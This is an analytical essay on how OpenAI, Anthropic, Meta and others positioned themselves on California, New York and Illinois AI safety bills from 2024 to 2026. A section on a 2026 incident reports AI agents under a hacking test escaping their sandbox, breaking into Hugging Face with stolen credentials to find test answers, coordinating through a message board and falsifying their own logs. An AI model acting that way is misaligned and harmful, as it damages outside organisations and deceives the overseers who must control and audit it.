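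The timing of OpenAI's letter is consistent with positioning. The bill had been public for six months, and OpenAI's staff had been talking to Wiener's staff for several months. OpenAI sent the letter only after Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, and eight Californian members of Congress had opposed the bill, and Kwon cited their opposition. With prominent Democrats already opposed, OpenAI risked less by joining them. But the Assembly was about to vote, so any opponent would have wanted to be heard then.

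### Anthropic

A month earlier, in a "support if amended" letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote that it did not support the current bill but would if legislators made all the changes it requested. If they made only some, it "may or may not" support the result.

Anthropic's main objection was to the state punishing developers before any harm had happened. Its leaders had spent months writing their own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. State officials with no experience of building frontier models would probably do worse. Anthropic proposed that every developer publish a safety plan and decide its contents. The state could act before any harm if a developer had no plan, did not follow it or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. If a catastrophe happened and a poor plan had contributed to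 it, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

Anthropic defended this last part by comparing AI developers with laptop makers. Courts don't blame a laptop maker when a terrorist uses its laptop to plan an attack, because the maker cannot prevent it. A developer can train a model to refuse to help, and Anthropic argued that developers therefore have a duty to try.

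| Anthropic's request in July | In the amended bill? | Who would benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Far less enforcement before harm | Mostly; the Attorney General could still seek court orders | All covered developers |
| No Frontier Model Division | Yes, but another agency took over its main powers | All covered developers |
| Quality of the safety plan counts in judging reasonable care | Yes | Developers with strong plans |
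| No uniform price lists for models and computing power | Yes | Developers and cloud companies |
| No customer checks by cloud companies | No | Cloud companies and their largest customers |
| 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | No | All covered developers |
| Narrower whistleblower protection | Only slightly, for contractors | All covered developers |

Most of these changes would have lowered costs for every large developer, including Anthropic. Two of the requests that failed are particularly hard to explain by rivalry. Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic and also rent out computing power, would have had to carry out the customer checks. Anthropic had some interest in removing the checks because it rents computing power and would have been subject to them as a customer, but a company trying to burden its competitors would probably have accepted that inconvenience.

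Anthropic's request that legislators narrow the whistleblower clause is even more telling, because that clause was the one most likely to embarrass OpenAI. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that legislators had strengthened the clause in June, shortly after Vox reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign nondisparagement agreements or risk losing their stock options. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, said the bill would have prevented a safety violation he witnessed there in 2022, or led an employee to report it promptly.

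Of Anthropic's requests, the one about the quality of safety plans favoured the company most. Anthropic had published the industry's first such plan and put a lot of work into it, so it could expect to do well when a court compared developers. But Google and OpenAI had plans too, and the comparison would mainly have hurt companies without one. Liability for other people's misuse would also have been hardest on Meta, although the original bill already made developers consider what others might do with their models. Anthropic proposed relaxing enforcement of that duty for Meta as well as itself.

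Anthropic supported duties that resembled its existing practice and resisted those that went further, such as the 72-hour deadline. That pattern looks like commercial interest. Its acceptance of liability is harder to classify. A company that privately thinks catastrophes are very unlikely would expect liability for them to cost it little, so outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic was offering to give up without knowing how likely it thought they were.

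On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom. Some accounts describe Anthropic as neutral by this point. Others, including Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), treat the letter as support. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) called the bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and wrote that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". Amodei listed the bill's advantages and remaining problems but never asked Newsom to sign it. Anthropic was therefore mildly in favour of the bill but did not endorse it.

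The weakness of this support is also evidence of motive. The bill was still undecided, and a clear endorsement from a frontier developer might have helped it. A company eager to have its competitors regulated would presumably have given one, and perhaps a company convinced that the bill was urgently needed would have too. Amodei warned of serious misuse in as little as one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time, which is a real difference from OpenAI. But he was also unsure whether this bill would work, and there is no strong reason to think he was hiding a firmer view.

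### Google, Meta and the claim of a moat

Google took an "oppose unless amended" position. In a letter that The Markup quoted, it complained that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". As a cloud company, Google would have faced the customer checks as well as the duties on developers. Fines for failing to make those checks were capped at $50,000 for a first violation and $10 million in total for related violations, so they were a small part of Google's potential losses under the bill.

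Meta probably had the most to lose. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a June letter to Wiener in which Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, raised "significant concerns" and objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". When Meta publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards. SB 1047 would have required Meta to consider what such altered copies could do, and barred it from releasing the original if they posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Meta also cannot block people who misuse a model running on somebody else's computer, as OpenAI can with ChatGPT users.

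The amendments did little about this. The shutdown requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled, so it was never the main problem. The $10 million exemption protected people who adapted Meta's models, but Meta still had to anticipate what those people might do. The Los Angeles Times reported that Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, called SB 1047 "a really hard bill to red line and fix". If Meta's problem was responsibility for a model after release, small wording changes would not have solved it. The business-model explanation predicts this kind of opposition.

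Meta's exposure also supports the best argument that the bill would have protected large companies from new competition. Many startups build on free models because they can't afford to train their own, as Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* points out. If liability had stopped Meta from releasing models, those startups might have had to pay OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The usual reply, that startups were exempt because they don't spend $100 million training a model, doesn't address this problem. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) warned that the bill would further concentrate AI in the hands of a few large companies. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has spent decades competing with such companies, so it was not simply repeating their arguments.

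As an account of motives, however, the moat theory has an obvious problem, because the moat would have protected OpenAI and Google, and both opposed the bill. The large trade associations also opposed it. After the amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce and other groups issued a *Floor Alert* (2024) that urged legislators to vote no and insisted that no fine-tuning could fix the bill. In its request for a veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to the liability, the customer checks and the shutdown requirement. Among the companies selling access to closed models, only Anthropic leaned in favour, and it had asked for a weaker bill.

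OpenAI and Google's opposition to the bill suggests that they expected to lose more from its liability and its restrictions on release than they could gain from Meta's difficulties. They also knew their own costs better than Mozilla did. The bill could still have harmed competition, since a law can protect companies that opposed it.

### Elon Musk

Shortly before the Assembly vote, Elon Musk unexpectedly endorsed the bill, calling it a "tough call" that would "make some people upset", Ghaffary reported. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, fallen out with its leaders and started xAI to compete with it. He was suing OpenAI at the time, and he endorsed the bill within a week of OpenAI's letter opposing it, so the rivalry may have influenced his decision.

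But the bill was a poor way for Musk to hurt OpenAI. It would have covered xAI as soon as xAI trained a large enough model. Anthropic's letters list OpenAI, but not xAI, among the companies that already had a safety framework, so xAI would have had more new work to do. The clauses on liability and release would have applied equally to both companies. The whistleblower protections might have caused OpenAI more trouble in the short run, but that seems like little reason for Musk to accept the rest of the bill.

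On balance, Musk's endorsement fits his long-stated beliefs better than a plan to damage OpenAI. He was warning publicly about the dangers of AI in 2014, before OpenAI or xAI existed. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but this is weaker evidence because he founded xAI the same year. His endorsement is only modest evidence of how much he was willing to sacrifice for his beliefs, since he gave up very little by making a public statement, and the bill had already passed most of its stages.

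### The employees' letter and the veto

Some employees at Meta, OpenAI and Google disagreed with their employers and signed a letter supporting the bill, according to Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter*. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reports that two former OpenAI researchers separately criticised the company's opposition. The signatories had something to gain from the whistleblower protections, but those with shares or options also had a financial stake in their employers' success. Their support makes it harder to treat each company as having a single set of beliefs, because people who worked on the same technology and could see much of the same evidence reached different conclusions about the bill from the executives who set company policy.

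*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the Assembly vote as 49 to 15. Ghaffary reported 41 to 9, and the totals probably differ because members added votes after the first count. The bill then went to Newsom, who had warned in May against regulating too much and chasing "a shiny object". He vetoed it on 29 September.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models it covered. He wrote that the criteria were based on size and cost, while smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and so would impose strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence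 about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom's reasons for vetoing the bill were not the companies' main arguments. He rejected OpenAI's central argument, that California should leave national security risks to Washington, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He did not mention the customer checks, and he wanted "severe consequences for bad actors". Taken literally, his complaint about small models would support a law covering more developers, which none of the companies had requested. He did share their concern about slowing innovation, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

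Newsom may have been persuaded by the lobbying and preferred to give other reasons. Members of his own party in Congress had urged a veto, and KQED saw signs before his decision that industry pressure might prevail. But the veto message doesn't show which company's argument persuaded him, if any did. It also left Wiener with a problem, because covering smaller models to meet Newsom's objection would have turned far more of the industry against the bill. Wiener's next attempt, the much narrower SB 53, kept the focus on the largest developers and dropped most of the provisions they had fought over.

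## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, 2025 to 2026

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group. In its June 2025 report, the group favoured transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and Senator Wiener used SB 53 to put some of its recommendations into law.

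SB 53 is closer to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024 than to SB 1047. Each developer writes its own safety framework. The state can fine a developer for having no framework, violating its own or lying about it, but not for having a weak one. The bill left out the shared liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had also proposed.

### What SB 53 requires and what legislators cut

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state regular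 confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts about a model, such as its release date and intended uses.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable agency within 24 hours. The law protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation, and large developers must give them an internal channel for anonymous reports.

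Legislators weakened the bill considerably between July and September 2025. The committee wrote that they did so "to address opposition concerns".

| Subject | Earlier version | Final version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Yearly revenue that triggers the full duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
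| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Power to change which developers the law covers | Attorney General | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for a company that owes the full duties, so the law relies mostly on embarrassment. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late changes that narrowed who could claim whistleblower protection. Dropping the audits probably mattered more, because without them the state has to learn from the developer or one of its employees that the company has broken its own framework.

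### Who stood where in 2025

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only days before it passed, as Gizmodo noted. Its letter describes the confidential summaries that the September amendments introduced, so the company was endorsing the weakened version. By then, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser and a prominent critic of SB 1047, had already put the chance of Newsom signing the bill by the end of September at about 75 per cent, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

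Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, and said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar ones. It argued that without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. This argument could reflect a sincere worry about the industry, including Anthropic itself, or a wish to stop competitors from saving money on measures that Anthropic intended to keep paying for. The bill could do little to hurt the companies Anthropic named, since they already did most of what it required and its costs were mostly fixed. Endorsing it also required little of Anthropic, so the endorsement is only weak evidence of any motive.

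OpenAI registered no position. On 12 August 2025 it published a letter to Newsom about state regulation in general, and the announcement did not mention SB 53. OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Union's AI Code of Practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models for national security risks.

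OpenAI had already done both. Under its own proposal, it would have complied with SB 53 from the first day without publishing or reporting anything more to California, although it would still have had to honour the European code. That is a large concession to request in the name of consistency. The argument for consistency may still have been sincere, because a developer that has to describe the same tests to three governments does waste some effort.

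The final law contains a much narrower version of the idea. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal standard instead of the state's, but only if the federal standard is at least as strict. A voluntary agreement with a federal agency would probably not qualify.

OpenAI also argued that California should spare startups. "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot," it wrote, and it compared the danger to the effect of a 1970 state environmental law that made housing much harder to build. In a joint letter, TechNet and two other trade associations complained that the bill ignored small developers, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a powerful model. If OpenAI was still a member of TechNet, its request that Newsom protect small developers conflicted with its own association's position.

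The associations' point about DeepSeek was reasonable, and Newsom's experts had made it too. But extending the full duties to small developers would also have given the bill many new opponents, so an association that wanted to stop the bill had a tactical reason to ask for the extension.

The associations' letter reflects Meta's interests more clearly than anything Meta filed under its own name. The associations wanted the bill to say that a developer has no duties for a model that unrelated people have substantially modified, and they specifically mentioned open-source models. Such duties had been Meta's main objection to SB 1047. The request fits the business-model explanation well, because it would help any company that gives its models away, whoever its competitors are. Two other groups whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress,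 opposed SB 53 outright.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Assembly member Alex Bores wrote the bill and later became a target of the AI industry's election spending. The two bills required similar safety frameworks and covered similar risks, but the June version of RAISE was harsher. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and protected contractors as well as employees. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, 30 times California's maximum.

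OpenAI's August letter had asked California to create "a national model for other states to follow". SB 53 then became the obvious candidate, so a company that wanted New York to match California was in effect asking for smaller fines and a longer deadline. Any developer operating in both states has an interest in matching rules, so an observer can't tell from such a request whether the company prefers strict or mild ones. New York kept its 72-hour deadline when Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December.

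OpenAI backed SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it and later backed the New York law too, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September 2026 the company's chief global affairs officer wrote that OpenAI "has supported" both laws, which is true of the period after SB 53 became law. Nathan Calvin, who had worked for a sponsor of SB 1047 and followed OpenAI's conduct on SB 53, called a similar statement "a little funny".

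### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had confined the models to a network whose only route to the internet was an internal service that fetched software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods.

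Around 1,200 AI agents (copies of the models working without supervision) found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack, Mission Local reported. They also falsified parts of their own activity logs. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to OpenAI's tests.

OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report any of this. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, which the falsified logs seem to fit. But it requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe and excludes evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour. OpenAI's test was arguably designed to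 bring out hacking, not deception, but the state did not take that view.

Part of this gap may date from the 2025 negotiations, when one concession to SB 53's opponents limited some categories of incident to cases in which someone was actually harmed. The committee did not specify which categories, so it is unclear whether the earlier text would have covered the hack.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered it. He had an interest in saying so, since he wrote the bill and was running for Congress, but the claim is plausible. SB 1047 would have required developers to secure a model before training it, while SB 53 has few requirements for models still in development. SB 1047's audits would also have given outsiders a chance to inspect OpenAI's controls.

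### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI called for California to amend SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for serious incidents, according to the LinkedIn post that Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes. It also wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The Next Web described it as the first major AI developer to request changes to the law. (Engadget dates OpenAI's opposition to SB 53 to 2024, which confuses it with SB 1047.)

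The request addressed what had gone wrong, since Hugging Face had noticed the attack before OpenAI understood its source, and better monitoring might have reversed that order. But OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. An agent that wrecked a system without compromising confidential information would arguably not have counted. By 9 September, OpenAI had broadened its definition to include altering or destroying another organisation's systems, and also wanted developers to notify victims promptly.

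OpenAI gave several reasons. It said it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". Congress had not passed a national law, so states would have to build the standard themselves, an approach OpenAI calls reverse federalism. It also said that the models had become more capable. Only this last reason was new. OpenAI had often argued for consistent standards before, usually as a reason for states to do less.

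The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico, cited by The Next Web, doubted that the amendments could pass in time. Eighteen days before the request, the chief executive of Hugging Face had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks.

### The September endorsements

OpenAI's endorsement of four more California bills is easy to confirm, because it published them under an executive's name. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, announced support for:

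- SB 813, which sets up a process for approving organisations that assess AI risks
- AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors
- SB 1119, which protects children who use companion chatbots
- AB 1864, which makes companies that sell synthetic DNA or the equipment to make it follow federal screening standards

Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, added that the company had not endorsed some of these bills before and had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities".

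The post was dated 9 September, after the legislature had passed all four bills. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 that day, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), so OpenAI's public support for those two could hardly have influenced him. He signed AB 1864 three weeks later, as the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) records. OpenAI had supported SB 1119 earlier, in a 28 August letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), pointing out that ChatGPT already gave teenagers many of the bill's protections.

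The two audit laws also burden OpenAI less than their subject suggests. According to Xinhua, they set standards for auditors and for organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors starting in 2029. They do not restore the audit requirement that legislators cut from SB 53. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, still opposed both laws, arguing that California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were unfinished. OpenAI had made much the same complaint about state rules a year earlier.

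### Small firms, in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's request drew the same objection that OpenAI had raised in 2025. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that stricter rules would push costs onto "smaller upstarts" and could create a "moat" around companies like OpenAI. But he also thought the protections might be necessary, and saw no contradiction between the two views. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) presented his objection alongside OpenAI's earlier comment about early-stage teams.

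The comparison is awkward for OpenAI, but both versions of the argument are flawed because SB 53 barely affects early-stage teams. Hardly any of them train a model with 10^26 operations, and one that did would still be exempt from most of the law until its revenue passed $500 million. Even the version legislators were considering when OpenAI wrote to Newsom reserved its main duties for companies with more than $100 million in revenue. Kimura's warning depends on California later extending the law to more companies. OpenAI was at least not asking for such an extension, since Lehane wrote that federal safety rules should apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories".

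Any commercial harm from the 2026 request would have fallen on OpenAI's large competitors. The rivalry explanation is stronger here than it was for SB 53 itself. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used a meaningful amount of computing power. A rule that slows training can hold back a competitor's next model. OpenAI had also paused some of its own training for two weeks, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, was still on hold. It had an obvious interest in having others slow down too. The Next Web cited a Google DeepMind employee's comments to Business Insider doubting that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily.

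That may explain why OpenAI wanted the rule to bind everyone, but it is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI changed its mind. OpenAI had the same competitors in 2025, and the embarrassing incident was its own. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar break-ins and presumably had to improve their controls anyway, so it is not at all clear that the rule would have been a heavier burden on them than on OpenAI.

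### What a reversed position is worth

OpenAI could change its position on state safety rules without being inconsistent, because opposing them had become much riskier for the company. In August 2025, SB 53 was still a bill that lobbying could weaken, and no developer had disclosed a break-in like OpenAI's. A year later, the law was in force, California's Attorney General had announced an investigation into OpenAI's hack, and members of Congress were demanding records from the company.

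OpenAI's reversal makes each position poor evidence of a lasting preference, though it doesn't prove that the company was insincere in either year. Anyone who concluded from the 2025 letter that OpenAI opposed state safety laws would have predicted its 2026 behaviour badly, and there is no reason to think the 2026 position is more permanent.

The parts of OpenAI's position that survived the reversal are more informative. OpenAI preferred federal rules in 2024, 2025 and September 2026, when Lehane still wanted the requirement for independent assessments to come from Congress. Its requests also stayed close to what it was already doing. In 2025 it asked California to give it credit for two commitments it had already made. In 2026 it asked for monitoring, and within three weeks Lehane reported that OpenAI had expanded its monitoring of models during training and evaluation. Anthropic's support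 for SB 53 followed the same pattern. Both companies seem to prefer rules they have already paid to comply with, which suggests that compliance costs influence their positions even when their business models stay the same.

Positioning is the motive that best fits the timing of OpenAI's endorsements. OpenAI supported SB 53 after Newsom signed it, the RAISE Act after New York's legislature had passed it, and two audit bills on the day they became law. It asked for a stricter SB 53 when there was almost no time left to pass one. Illinois's SB 315, which requires yearly audits, is an exception, because OpenAI endorsed it before the legislature passed it. In a more cynical version of this explanation, which The Next Web attributes to Business Insider's Pranav Dixit, OpenAI gets to advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

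A change of belief explains some of OpenAI's actions that positioning doesn't. OpenAI delayed its own research, a much bigger sacrifice than a LinkedIn post, and required an alignment evaluation (a check on whether a model behaves as intended) before wider internal use of its new model, Astra. A company that had learned something frightening about its models would do this. But OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill before the public knew about the hack, so the hack cannot have started the change, although growing capabilities might have. OpenAI also limited what outside investigators could examine. They agreed not to assess whether its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. Fear of lawsuits could explain those limits, but a company that mainly wanted to find out what had gone wrong would be unlikely to set them. On the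 evidence up to September, positioning probably explains when OpenAI changed its public stance, and a real change of belief may explain part of what it did internally.

California may soon provide better evidence of whether OpenAI believes in the safety rules it supports. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, including a version of the "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). His order mentions AI agents working together to defeat their developers' security (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). In November his office announced the next steps toward mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). OpenAI opposed the vetoed bill in 2024. If it supports a shutdown requirement while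 the wording is still open, and before its competitors have accepted it, that will be much stronger evidence of belief than its September endorsements.

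## Liability and outside audits in Illinois and Massachusetts, 2026

OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 before either chamber had voted on it. A month earlier, it was still backing SB 3444, the bill with the liability shield.

### The February bills

State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), on 4 February. It would have shielded developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. This protection would have applied if the model had helped someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or if it had acted without meaningful human intervention and done something that would be a crime if a person did it.

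To get this protection, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on the model's risks. It would then be liable only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that state of mind typically doesn't matter when a company does something highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case.

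SB 3444 had no test of the safety protocol's quality, so a developer would have had the same protection whether it followed a good protocol or a poor one. In 2024 Anthropic had proposed that a developer share liability for a catastrophe if a poor safety plan contributed to it.

A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models. Six months earlier, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) had asked California to recognise the same two commitments, both of which OpenAI had already made. The bill suited OpenAI unusually well, though the match doesn't prove that OpenAI wrote the clause.

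SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have required large frontier developers and the operators of large chatbots to publish and follow a safety plan. Every year an outside auditor would have checked whether a developer had followed its plan, whether the plan was clear enough to check, and whether the developer's public statements might be false or misleading. The plan would also have had to be good enough to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk if carried out, and the bill would have barred developers from using or releasing a model that posed such a risk. This ban resembles the one in California's SB 1047, but the state's SB 53 does not include one.

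SB 3261 required plans and incident reports on cases where a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. It let the attorney general seek fines for violations but did not give families a new right to sue. Munis overstated the bill in writing that it would make developers liable for these harms.

By mid-April Anthropic was supporting SB 3261 and opposing SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called SB 3444's liability shield a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates it, since the shield covered only catastrophes. But the shield would have covered Anthropic as well as OpenAI, so Anthropic was opposing a protection it could have used itself. It probably wasn't giving up much, because experts told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass.

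### The ChatGPT lawsuits

Several families have sued OpenAI for wrongful death after relatives who had talked with ChatGPT died by suicide. Gizmodo's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois* argues that these suits "almost certainly" sped up OpenAI's efforts to get ahead of laws that would burden it, and presents SB 3444 as part of those efforts.

The text of SB 3444 gives this explanation little support, because a suit over one death falls far below the bill's threshold of 100 victims. A lawyer might try to combine separate cases, since SB 3444, unlike SB 315, did not require all the victims to be hurt in a single incident. But the combined cases would still have needed at least 100 victims. OpenAI would also have had to persuade a court that ChatGPT had done something that would be a crime if a person did it, an argument few companies would want to make about their own product.

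The suits may have had an indirect effect, since a company that has learned how expensive and embarrassing a wrongful-death case can be might worry more about a much larger one. But the risk of damages big enough to bankrupt it gives any frontier developer a sufficient business reason to want a shield, even without the ChatGPT cases. That doesn't explain why Anthropic, which had the same reason, opposed one. Anthropic's position does match what it proposed in 2024, which is some evidence that it believes in that position. According to Gizmodo, though, some of Anthropic's pro-safety positions "come down to marketing", and opposing an unpopular bill with little chance of passing would be an easy way to market itself.

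The lawsuits give OpenAI a better reason to have disliked SB 3261, which would have required it to publish how it protects children from self-harm and to report some deaths and injuries of minors within 15 days. But OpenAI doesn't oppose all such rules, since it supported California's SB 1119 in August.

### OpenAI drops the shield

In written testimony on 12 May, OpenAI withdrew its support for SB 3444 and endorsed SB 315. This was the first time the company had backed mandatory outside audits in state legislation, according to X-Risk Daily's *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (2026). Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote that OpenAI did "not support the liability safe harbor" in SB 3444, as quoted by Capitol Fax. She said OpenAI had testified for the bill partly because it "helped establish a pathway toward harmonization with emerging national standards".

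SB 3444 did have harmonisation clauses. A developer that complied with a similar law in another state would automatically have complied with SB 3444, and the Act would have lapsed once the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

OpenAI's claim to have been "silent" on the liability shield is hard to accept, because SB 3444 would have done almost nothing without it. The bill made publishing a safety protocol a condition of the shield, not a requirement for all developers. A developer that didn't publish one would have faced ordinary liability law but no fine. The only violation the bill defined was misleading the attorney general about a federal agreement.

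A commenter on Capitol Fax offers a more charitable interpretation, that sponsors often file a bill with best-case language to leave room to negotiate. OpenAI may have regarded the shield as an opening bid. Even if so, it still wanted less liability, and a spokesperson told Wired in April that OpenAI supported the bill's approach.

Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* suggests that OpenAI had "seen which way the wind is blowing". That explains its withdrawal of support for SB 3444 well, since the bill had little chance of passing and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI had called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". It explains the endorsement of SB 315 less well, because OpenAI could have dropped SB 3444 without supporting another bill. Audits were also not certain to survive, since New York's legislators had taken them out of the RAISE Act after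 the industry objected.

### SB 315 as signed

The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, after replacing the entire text of an older bill. The House passed it unanimously six days later, according to The Framework Podcast (2026). Transformer described SB 315 as SB 3261 under a new number, but the final law also borrowed from SB 3312. That bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), had the same title as the law and sent incident reports to the same state agency.

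The law itself, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, puts its main duties on the same large developers as SB 53, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue. It starts in two stages, which has caused some confusion:

- From 1 January 2027, developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also publish basic information about each new model. The large ones must file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs.
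- From 1 January 2028, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year.

*The State AI Law War* (Tokmakov, 2026) gives 2028 as the starting date for everything. It also defines catastrophic property damage as over $1 million, but the statute sets the threshold at over $1 billion. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it.

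The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents, but it can restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The audits test whether companies comply with "their own standards", as NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) puts it, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

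| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supporters | OpenAI, until May | Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Outside audit | None | Yearly; the attorney general could read the report | Yearly; the developer publishes a redacted report |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | None | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Child protection plan | No | Yes | No |
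| Maximum fine for a large developer | None specified | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Effect on lawsuits over catastrophes | Blocked most of them | No change | No change |

Late amendments delayed some duties from 2027 to 2028, clarified who could be an auditor, and stated explicitly that the law created no new civil liability. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* lists Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans and the nonprofit Secure AI Project among those who requested changes, but does not specify who requested which change, including the delay.

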